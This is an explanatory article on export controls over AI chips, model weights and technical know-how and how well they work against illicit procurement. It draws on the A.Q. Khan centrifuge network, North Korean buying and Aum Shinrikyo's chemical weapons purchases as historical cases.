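# Export controls on AI chips, model weights and know-how against illicit procurement by non-state actors

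## How export controls work, and what a non-state actor is

Export controls are national laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They apply to arms and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as vacuum pumps, chemicals and computer chips. Most exports need no licence. Officials review sales individually only for certain items, buyers and purposes. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Officials and researchers disagree about how far the controls can cover model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has the file run it) and the know-how behind chips and weights.

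Many of the people who try to evade these laws are private. United Nations Security Council resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned. The resolution obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of such actors. The definition covers two very different kinds of buyer. Brokers obtain controlled goods for someone else, often a state weapons programme or a company, while terrorist organisations and armed sects want the technology for themselves. Most enforcement over AI chips so far has concerned brokers, and evidence about them cannot be assumed to apply to groups seeking the technology for their own use.

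### Classifying a chip

Suppose a distributor in the United States receives an order for a thousand Nvidia H100s, a processor built for AI data centres, from a company abroad. The distributor must first find out whether the chip is on the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a branch of the Commerce Department, keeps that list as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and every entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number or ECCN. Advanced chips belong to ECCN 3A090, where the test is arithmetic. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and its result is the chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

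TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TOPS or TFLOPS figure they advertise. The bit length is the size of the largest input to the multiplication, commonly 8 or 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

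Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* derives the H100's 16-bit rate from its hardware. The chip has 528 tensor cores (the units that do matrix arithmetic), and each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles a second. That makes about 989.4 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 989.4 by 16, the bit length, gives a TPP of about 15,830.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS for the same 16-bit work, twice Lockwood's figure, because the company counts "sparsity", a technique that skips the arithmetic when two of every four values are zero. BIS counts only dense calculation, so an exporter who multiplied the advertised number by 16 would get about 31,700, double the legal value. Half the datasheet's 8-bit figure of 3,958 is 1,979, and multiplying that by 8 gives the same legal value, 15,832.

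The main threshold in ECCN 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller, denser chips, those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's relevant area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers some weaker data-centre chips. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. All of these tests apply to each chip separately, so an order for ten thousand chips with a TPP of 1,500 does not trigger the entry.

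### From licence to later check

Whether the distributor needs a licence also depends on where the chips are going. Under the 2023 rule, chips in ECCN 3A090 need one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country is also on either of two US lists of closer partners. The three groups list countries of concern for national security, missile and arms-embargo reasons, and D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations in these groups.

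If the buyer's country is in one of these groups, the distributor applies for a licence. According to the regulation as reproduced in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs rules, the application must include a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, which here is about 15.8 million for the thousand chips. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order. This stops a distributor from getting a licence for more chips than a respectable customer ordered and then finding other buyers for the rest.

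The buyer then has to state who will use the goods. In the arms and dual-use trade, buyers often do this with an end-user certificate, which identifies the final recipient, the address and the intended use, and certifies that the recipient does not intend to pass the goods on. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Illicit technology transfers to countries of concern* explains that traffickers forge these certificates and buy through front companies, some of which don't exist long enough to be added to a sanctions list. Sometimes the end user is real but takes the equipment apart and copies it for an unknown client.

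Customs officers can compare the goods with the papers during shipment, though the Elcano paper also describes customs entries that are vague, inaccurate or missing the name of the goods. The licence conditions still apply after delivery. If the buyer sells the chips to a company in a third country, US law treats the sale as a re-export, which may need its own licence. A sale within the same country may need one too. The paperwork exists mainly to prevent diversion, which is the movement of an item from its declared destination, user or use to an unauthorised one.

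Finally, US officials may visit to check where the goods ended up. A buyer who obstructs the check risks being added to the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required a link between the party's conduct and the failure to produce a "complete, accurate and useful check", but did not require the party to refuse expressly. Before the visit, the licensing office has mostly seen documents, many of them written by the buyer.

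### Lists, uses, users and the catch-all

The H100 sale falls under a list-based control because of the chip's specifications. List-based controls are very useful because an honest seller can tell from a datasheet whether a product is covered, but they don't restrict the sale of anything that isn't on the list.

An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022), for example, restricted certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. An end-user control, such as the Entity List, depends on who the user is, and names are easy to change. BIS tried to address this by extending end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. It then suspended that change for a year, until 9 November 2026, unless it granted a further suspension (BIS, 2025).

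A catch-all control applies to an unlisted item because of its known or suspected end use or end user. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the usual triggers are that the item is meant for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological) or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Catch-alls can cover ordinary parts that no list will ever name. The Elcano Royal Institute objects that governments designed these clauses for exceptional cases and now use them often, which leaves companies unsure what the law requires. The complaint is fair, but the alternative is to leave unlisted parts uncontrolled, and investigators have found many of those in Russian weapons. The more serious limit is that a catch-all depends on the seller or the government knowing or suspecting what the buyer plans to do, and much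 of a broker's work is hiding this from both.

### Software, know-how and the exemption for published information

Export controls cover software and technology as well as physical goods. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, described below, define technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can be data, such as blueprints, formulae and models, or assistance, such as training. Unless a control list names it directly, software is controlled only if it is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technology only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. In SIPRI's reading, basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly not count as "required" because they serve so many purposes, even where the finished model is controlled.

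An intangible transfer is an export of software or technical information by electronic means or by word of mouth, such as through an email attachment, a download or a telephone call. Customs officers do not see these transfers, so enforcement depends on investigations, audits that use digital forensics, and how strictly exporters control who can open which files. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

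The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published*, a section of the EAR, exempts unclassified technology or software, with limited exceptions, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. Library collections, open subscriptions and unlimited distribution at a conference all count, and a summary from a US national laboratory, SLAC's *Publicly Available*, confirms that posting on a public website does too. The exemption was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Published*, part of the continuously updated online federal regulations. The Bureau's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* also exempts results that researchers intend to publish, but not controlled information that a company gives them to do the work.

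The general exemption applies to information that is publicly available, regardless of how dangerous it is or who will read it. The publisher of a file needs no licence, whether a university or a terrorist cell downloads it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are therefore generally not subject to export control. For the same reason, controls on information can be most effective against a buyer who needs something secret.

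### How US law follows goods abroad

Most countries control what leaves their own territory, but the United States also claims control over US-origin goods as they move from one foreign country to another. Its re-export rules can also cover foreign-made goods that contain US content, though Bureau of Industry and Security guidance exempts certain items with less than a minimum ("de minimis") share of that content.

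The foreign direct product rule goes further still, because the item need not contain anything American. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, works in three steps:

1. The item is the direct product of specified US-controlled technology or software, or it comes from a foreign plant where the plant itself, or an essential piece of its equipment, is the direct product of such US technology or software.
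2. The item is an advanced chip, or a computer or component in a related entry, or certain technology for making them.
3. The parties know that it is going to a country in the controlled groups, or to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5.

A factory in Taiwan might make an advanced chip with US design software and machines, and a dealer in Singapore might sell it to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company. That sale can need a US licence, even though no party is American and the chip has never been in the United States. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS kept this rule in November 2026, and a foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after it is built into a foreign-made server.

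US export controls can apply abroad, but US agencies have no enforcement powers of their own in Singapore or Malaysia and depend on local authorities, who may disagree with them. The Elcano Royal Institute counts fewer than 40 states willing to apply restrictive measures beyond those of the UN Security Council. It describes nearly 150 others as a grey zone, where resale may breach a contract with the supplier or may not break any rule.

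### The four supplier groups

A licence requirement in one country achieves little if a competitor in another can sell the same machine without one. Exporting states therefore formed supplier groups, which agree on common control lists. Four of these groups matter here, and their founding years come from the Elcano paper.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) lists nuclear material, reactors and equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, together with dual-use goods that a weapons programme would need.

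The Australia Group (1985) covers chemical and biological weapons. Its lists contain precursor chemicals, dangerous microbes and toxins, and production equipment such as reactors and fermenters.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) lists rockets and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with their engines, guidance systems and materials.

The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) has the widest scope: conventional arms, plus a long dual-use list that runs through electronics, computers, telecommunications and software.

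All four groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry. None is a treaty, and their lists bind a company only once its own government has written them into national law. Some members interpret the same terms more strictly than others, as SIPRI observes of "specially designed". Non-members have no obligations to the groups.

The US adopted its chip controls outside these groups. A member of Congress passed on one constituent's complaint that the October 2022 rule shut out basic US products and that foreign-made ones would replace them. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared concerns about "unilateral controls" and an uneven playing field, but it kept the controls. The foreign direct product rule partly makes up for the lack of a common list.

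### United States chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and computers containing them. A year later it introduced the total processing performance (TPP) test and extended the controls to many more countries and to foreign offices of companies from Macau or Group D:5. It added high-bandwidth memory, a component important for advanced computing, in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which widened the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) then loosened the policy towards China. It made it possible to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips with a TPP under 21,000. The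 conditions include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Re-exports to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. In November 2026 BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule and brought remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre, under control.

### Controls on brokers and controls on groups

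Every stage of the export control system can apply to a broker. He may misdescribe the goods, invent an end user or re-export without a licence, and each gives officials a chance to catch him. He can also be put on the Entity List, since the 2014 regulations allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to list a party for conduct that posed a risk of violations, without waiting for a conviction. One provision is aimed at brokers who supply procurement networks, which are sets of brokers, front companies, shippers and payers that together obtain controlled items. Under BIS's direct product rules for Russia and Belarus, officials may mark a listed entity as a "Procurement Entity" if it poses a significant risk of supplying or diverting goods to such networks for those countries' defence industries or intelligence services. Foreign-made goods then fall under US law when that entity is a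 party to the deal.

The United States relies mainly on lists of named parties to control exports to groups that buy for themselves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on exports and reexports to persons designated* (2012), licence applications to send a Specially Designated Global Terrorist any item subject to the EAR "generally will be denied". This applies to an office laptop as much as to an H100. The section did not affect separate criminal statutes, including the laws against material support for terrorism. A later provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, imposes licence requirements on transactions with certain people and organisations on the Treasury's sanctions list. Catch-all controls on chemical, biological and nuclear end uses can also block sales to an unlisted group if the seller knows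 or suspects the purpose.

The chip controls are poorly suited to this second kind of buyer. In a due-diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described them as designed against malicious "state and non-state" actors, yet the licence requirement in ECCN 3A090 depends on the destination country and, through related provisions, on where a company has its headquarters. That entry would not stop an unlisted extremist group in Germany from buying eight H100s from a German reseller. A government can designate the group only after noticing it, and designation then works only if the group buys in its own name. If the group uses an intermediary, the seller sees a broker, and stopping the sale depends on the controls on brokers.

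## The A.Q. Khan network: private suppliers to state weapons programmes

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for his country's nuclear weapons. He also sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, with the help of engineers, traders and small companies in Europe, Asia and Africa. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, count more than 50 key people in the network. The buyers were states, so the case is evidence about brokers rather than groups that want weapons for themselves.

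Whether Khan was a non-state actor depends on what his government had approved. Albright and Rietz write that he sold to Libya and Iran without government authority and went beyond what the government had approved in his dealings with North Korea. Khan admitted his guilt in 2004, received a pardon, and later claimed that he had only followed orders, a claim Albright and Rietz give little credibility. If it were true, the network would have been closer to a covert state export agency, though the European and Dubai traders around him would still have been private businessmen.

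### European drawings and a Dubai trader

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder, the rotor, inside a fixed casing. It takes in uranium hexafluoride gas and separates the lighter uranium isotope, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier one. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so an enrichment plant links thousands in cascades.

Khan learned about these centrifuges in the Netherlands in the early 1970s, while working for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. By most accounts, he copied its drawings before going home. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, examined the drawings that Libya had bought and reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) that the drawings resembled early European designs. An export licence does little to stop an employee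 from copying a drawing, and even less once the drawing is a computer file. Libya handed over two compact disks, one for each centrifuge model it had bought. One held a full set of drawings with assembly and test manuals, and the other held similar data.

The most detailed account of the network's trade is the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). It relies heavily on information from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whose family company dealt in computers. Tahir met Khan after winning contracts to sell air conditioning to his laboratory, and became his main intermediary. The police also had a reason to treat one local company leniently, because VOA, the US broadcaster, reported at the time that the prime minister's son was the major shareholder in its parent group. IAEA inspectors independently confirmed much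 of the outline, but not every allegation about individuals.

Tahir told the police that his work for Khan began in 1994 or 1995 with a sale to Iran. He sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai on a ship owned by an Iranian company. The buyer paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams, delivered in two briefcases. Because the centrifuges, by his account, were second-hand and came from Pakistan, no European licensing office received an export application that it could have refused.

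### Libya orders 10,000 centrifuges

Libya was a slower customer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official declined because the country lacked the skills and resources. Under a later agreement, Libya received some drawings and components in January 1991, which it thought were not worth what it had paid. Libya told the inspectors that the rest of the deal fell through in particular because of the embargo the UN Security Council imposed in 1992. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it.

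Libya went back to the network in 1995. Two years later it received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type, which it called the L-1, and parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two examples of a more advanced model, the L-2. It then ordered 5,000 L-2 machines and later raised the order to 10,000, with the pipework, vacuum equipment, drive systems and gas-handling stations for a whole plant. Libya had also discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride but received only about two. The Malaysian police described this material as enriched, but inspectors found natural and depleted uranium in their samples.

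No single company could have made such a plant without noticing what it was. Khan's side supplied the know-how, and intermediaries divided the manufacturing among subcontractors who each saw one part of it. The IAEA lists 13 countries where entities made or shipped items for the order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The network exploited countries with weak controls, but it also did a great deal of business in countries that had agreed to the group's common control lists.

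### The workshop in Malaysia

Tahir ordered many of the L-2's fixed parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, a machining company near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. He told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The order was worth an estimated 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time.

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal. The metal was in two common grades, 6061 and 6082, and the police noted that neither was controlled. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists aluminium tubes and bars more than 75 millimetres across only if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals, and these grades normally fall well short. A delivery note in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*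 describes a tube 212 millimetres across and 2.3 metres long. The tube was large enough for two centrifuge casings and exceeded the size threshold, but it was unlisted because of the strength threshold.

A catch-all control could have covered the aluminium if the seller or a government had known its purpose. German officials had at least one opportunity to ask questions, in October 2001, when the Singapore office asked its German parent for an urgent delivery. But the metal was going to Singapore, for a machine shop in Malaysia, and on paper it was an ordinary industrial sale.

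The finished parts were more suspicious than the metal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list covers casings and molecular pumps specially made for centrifuges, and SCOPE was making both. But Malaysia wasn't a member, and its Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such components. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They also showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who said they could not confidently identify them as centrifuge parts without seeing much more of the assembly.

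This defence is reasonable with regard to the shape of the parts, but there were other warning signs. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had placed in the factory as a consultant, took back his drawings whenever a component was finished and deleted the technical files from the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his own personnel file. The police found that the managers had been misled. Albright and Rietz report that nobody from the company ever faced trial, so no court has tested that finding.

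### False end users and transshipment

SCOPE sent the parts to Aryash Trading, a company in Dubai, in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing an export from SCOPE to Libya. An earlier delivery note, from August 2002, named a different Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods redirected to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. Malaysia had no legal reason to check the end user, and a check would have led to a trading company in a busy port.

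Tahir then shipped the goods from Dubai to Libya. Transshipment, the transfer of cargo to another vessel at an intermediate port, is normal in Dubai. It helped the network because officials in the exporting country saw a sale to the Emirates, and Libya received a delivery from the Emirates. An official would have had to compare papers from both journeys to discover the diversion.

### Suppliers in countries with controls

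The Swiss part of the network was a family business. Friedrich Tinner, who had known Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco supplied goods and expertise, including specialised vacuum valves. The network ordered 1,500 of these valves, which Albright and Rietz estimate from an invoice were worth up to three million Swiss francs. Swiss judges later presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million francs in all, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir. Switzerland had laws against this trade, but the authorities had not caught the Tinners, who eventually admitted breaking the War Matériel Act.

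According to Tahir, the British businessman Peter Griffin supplied the plans and a lathe for a workshop in Libya that was to make the parts the network could not buy. Tahir also said that Griffin twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to train in Spain. Griffin's son denied that he or his father had done anything illegal, and neither faced prosecution. Libya's order included training as well as hardware. Libya told inspectors that its engineers had been trained abroad in welding, mass spectrometers and computerised machining, but had received no practical training in running a centrifuge.

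The gas-handling equipment came from South Africa, also a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, was responsible for having it made. He worked with Gerhard Wisser, the German managing director of Krisch Engineering near Johannesburg, and Wisser's Swiss colleague Daniel Geiges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that in the 1980s German authorities revoked the export privileges of a company Wisser owned, after it sent nuclear-related components to South Africa. He was still able to work through another company on another continent.

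In September 2007 the Pretoria High Court convicted Wisser on seven counts after he pleaded guilty. One count, according to South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007), was the import and export of a flow-forming machine between November 2000 and December 2001. These machines shape thin-walled metal tubes, such as centrifuge rotors, and suitable models are on the suppliers' dual-use list. Although South Africa had a law and this list to work from, prosecutors needed several years, and evidence or other help from six foreign governments, to secure the conviction.

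### The BBC China

On 4 October 2003 officials at the Italian port of Taranto searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya, and seized five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police list nine kinds of part, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps, 4,525 flanges and 10,549 positioners. Each machine needed one casing, so there were enough casings for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered.

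The officials knew where to look because American and British intelligence had got inside the network. On 18 June 2003 the Tinners signed a one-million-dollar contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. According to the broadcaster Swissinfo, Urs Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment, but Swiss prosecutors could not satisfactorily establish this. The prosecutors did say that the three engineers had altered parts to stop them working properly, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*.

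Intelligence agencies identified what the parts were for. A licensing officer looking at an aluminium casing had no way to know that it belonged with a South African gas system and a set of Pakistani drawings. The Tinners knew at least some of this. Malaysia began to investigate only after CIA and MI6 officers went to its police in November 2003 with Tahir's name, SCOPE's name and the purpose of the parts.

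The operation did not stop every delivery. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) records that another container of L-2 parts from the BBC China escaped the search and reached Libya in March 2004. Libya, which had by then given up its programme, reported the delivery itself. Tahir claimed that he had also sent Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from a Turkish supplier, unobstructed, two weeks after the seizure. Some press reports date Urs Tinner's work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001. If they are right, the agency had a source in the network for two or three years while deliveries continued. However, court testimony by Tinner's father suggested that the cooperation started only in 2003.

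Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its weapons programmes. The seizure, often given as the reason, was probably one pressure among several, because Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since that March. The network's exposure was one of the reasons for Security Council resolution 1540, and Malaysia later passed an export control law.

### The trials

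The South African plant was still in a factory almost a year after the BBC China was searched. Police raided the premises of a company called Tradefin in September 2004 and found a two-storey installation packed for shipment, the German broadcaster DW reported. Wisser and Geiges at first said they thought the equipment was for water purification, but both later pleaded guilty.

The outcomes below come from Albright and Rietz, the news agency AFP, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian and a later report by DW (2012).

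| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, suspended, with three years of house arrest; confiscation of 6 million rand and over €2.8 million in assets |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, suspended; he was gravely ill |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Two years, suspended, after five months in custody |
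| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months, already served before trial |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months, already served before trial |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | No charge; four years of detention under an internal security law |
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardon, then several years of house arrest |

Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006. *Clandestine* (2006), an opinion column on Antiwar.com, argued that the network's trade had been secret but not illegal. That was largely true of SCOPE's part under Malaysian law, but wrong about Germany, South Africa and Switzerland, where courts later convicted six people.

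The Swiss case took more than eight years. The Bush administration pressed Switzerland not to prosecute the Tinners, and the Swiss government secretly ordered most of the evidence, about 900,000 files, to be destroyed. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from surviving copies. In September 2012 the court reluctantly accepted a plea bargain because it feared a full trial would collapse. The judges thought the sentences too light. They also refused to treat the family's work for the CIA as an important mitigating factor, and found that fear and money had been the main motives.

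Albright and Rietz, whose institute had helped the Swiss prosecutors, believe that the convictions will deter others. Their own evidence makes this hard to accept, because most of the network never went to court and the judges suspected that the Tinners still had money hidden. A supplier who studied the table above might reasonably decide that the risk was worth taking.

### Whether the controls failed

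Export controls arguably failed here. The network bought and sold for about two decades, and the IAEA called it "of decisive importance" to Libya's programme. Libya obtained working centrifuges, thousands of parts, uranium and documents on how to make a nuclear weapon. The sources describe no licence refusal that stopped any part of the L-2 order, and the eventual breakthrough came from spies.

The opposite view is that controls should be judged by the cost and delay they impose, and there is evidence for this too. Nearly twenty years after Khan's first offer, Libya had not completed a single cascade or enriched any uranium. It had to buy through middlemen who took large sums and delivered late or not at all. Lerch allegedly failed to obtain pipes for which Libya had already paid. Most importantly, Libya never received the rotating parts for its L-2 machines, without which the thousands of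 casings were useless. Rotors are much harder than casings to pass off as oilfield equipment, and the special steel and machinery for making them are on the suppliers' control lists.

But Libya's failure had other causes. Its officials said in 1984 that the technology was beyond them, and inspectors in 2004 found the L-2 components still in unopened boxes. The rotors may have been due for later delivery. The control lists don't deserve all the credit, since the flow-forming machine passed through South Africa even though the lists cover that kind of equipment. The clearest measurable delay followed the 1992 Security Council embargo on Libya, which did not approach the network again until 1995. The embargo applied to only one country, and some of the stored equipment went to Iran instead.

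The controls probably made Libya's programme slower and more expensive but could not have stopped it. The size of either effect is unknown. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency's 2008 report contains no total. The controls also helped indirectly, because a state that cannot buy openly has to rely on private intermediaries, whom intelligence agencies can recruit. According to the Swiss court, the Tinners turned to the CIA partly because Tahir was not paying them on time.

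### North Korea after Khan

North Korea was one of Khan's customers and has continued to buy abroad. *Shopping for Mass Destruction*, Daniel Salisbury's 2024 study for the British defence institute RUSI, finds that North Korea still needs foreign technology despite its progress with nuclear weapons and missiles. The country's procurement networks, like Khan's, use willing exporters and businesses that don't understand what they are selling, and deceive companies that try to comply with the law.

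One difference is the role of the state. In an article for NK News, Salisbury describes how North Korea uses its embassies and consulates for procurement, mostly in countries with advanced industries or weak regulation. Diplomats who buy for their government are state actors, but they deal with non-state brokers and companies. Putting those companies on a list does not stop the diplomats from looking for new ones.

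Salisbury also expects North Korea to need more highly specialised technology, which only a few niche suppliers can provide. This should help the authorities, since it is easier to warn a handful of specialist manufacturers than every company that sells aluminium tube. His earlier article, *North Korea’s Missile Programme and Supply-Side Controls*, acknowledged that the country had made huge advances in missiles under one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. In the 2024 paper, he concludes that it is still worth trying to deny North Korea technology.

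Russia could weaken that conclusion, because controls on brokers matter much less to a buyer that has a government willing to supply it. Salisbury considers North Korea's renewed relationship with Moscow perhaps the most important influence on its future procurement, since Russia could offer strategic technology directly or let North Korean agents buy openly from Russian companies. *Evaluating Russian support for North Korea’s nuclear weapons* (Crawford, Saiz Erausquin and Pawlus, 2026) examines how Russian technical and financial help might already be advancing the nuclear programme.

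## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that bought for itself

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that made chemical weapons in the early 1990s. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on trains in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 went to hospital. Unlike Khan, who sold to governments, Aum bought for its own use, and did much of its buying through companies it owned.

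The most detailed account of how the group did this is *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2012 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his co-authors interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

Shoko Asahara, a former acupuncturist, started the group as a yoga school in 1984. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. The group had about 4,000 followers by the end of that year. Asahara then ran for parliament, which cost the group about $7 million, and received 1,783 votes. After he lost, he ordered his closest followers to obtain bacteria that produce a deadly toxin.

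Aum Shinrikyo was rarely short of money for long. Staff investigators for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated its assets at more than $1 billion (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995), though they kept some of their sources secret.

### Buying through its own companies

The group used a dummy company even to buy land. In May 1990 its purchasing agent, Kiyohide Hayakawa, acquired a site in the village of Namino this way, and by that summer the group had installed equipment there to make a poison gas. Villagers protested when they learned who the new owner was, and in October police arrested three leaders on suspicion of fraud in the purchase. The police did not know about the gas, but the group expected a search and dismantled the equipment.

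Aum began again in 1993 near Mount Fuji, in the village of Kamikuishiki. Masami Tsuchiya, the group's best chemist, told interviewers that he ordered his first laboratory equipment openly, through an official affiliate, because he did not think the project was illegal. That August the leaders began buying chemicals for 70 tonnes of sarin. They set up two more dummy companies to place the orders, both subsidiaries of an existing one, Hasegawa Chemical.

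To a supplier, such an order looked like one Japanese chemical company buying from another. Danzig and colleagues write that the group could easily get chemicals of the necessary purity without attracting attention, because the chemicals had plausible business uses. A hospital run by the group gave it a similar excuse for buying biological supplies. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who also worked on the weapons, recalled that the group leased a reaction vessel from a well-known Japanese company whose name he had forgotten.

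Most of the chemicals were meant for a factory that the group called Satyan 7. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents had cost $30 million, not counting the laboratories, foreign trips and biological programme. About 100 members worked on the factory, but it never produced any sarin. The group used laboratories to make the sarin for its attacks, in far smaller amounts.

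Much of this buying was probably legal. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so ordering the ingredients for that purpose was not in itself a crime. A 1950 law required sellers of listed poisons to register and keep records, but a company with a convincing line of business could satisfy it. The group's clearest offences in acquiring technology were thefts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries factory in December 1994 to steal documents on tanks and artillery.

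### Shopping abroad

The group also looked for technology overseas. Its New York office, opened in 1987, tried to buy high-tech equipment, software and computer hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. Members went to Zaire in 1992 to look for a sample of the Ebola virus. In 1994 the group bought a military helicopter in Russia and smuggled it into Japan.

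Australian officials did intervene in one foreign trip. In September 1993 Asahara and 24 followers flew to Perth, on their way to a remote sheep station where they hoped to find uranium. Customs officers found chemicals in their luggage, including acid in bottles labelled as hand soap, and police seized two crates of chemicals and laboratory equipment. A court fined Nakagawa and another member 2,400 Australian dollars each for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. The group then replaced the chemicals and continued its journey. Australia refused the members visas when they tried to return in October.

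The Australian Federal Police later concluded that the visitors had tested a nerve agent on sheep. Nakagawa dismissed this as an internet rumour, and a chemist who reviewed the evidence for Danzig's team was not convinced by it. The officers in Perth had treated the chemicals as a danger to the aircraft, and nobody seems to have asked what a religious group wanted them for.

### What the authorities knew

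Families of recruits had been complaining to the police since 1989. That November a lawyer who represented some of them, Tsutsumi Sakamoto, disappeared with his wife and baby son. Members of the group had murdered all three. Relatives found one of the group's badges in the family's flat, but the police did not solve the case until after the subway attack. In June 1993 about 100 people in Tokyo's Koto ward complained of fumes from a building linked to the group. The police asked about the smell, and the group moved its anthrax work to Kamikuishiki. Two years later members admitted that they had been spraying anthrax bacteria from the Koto building, which turned out to be harmless bacteria.

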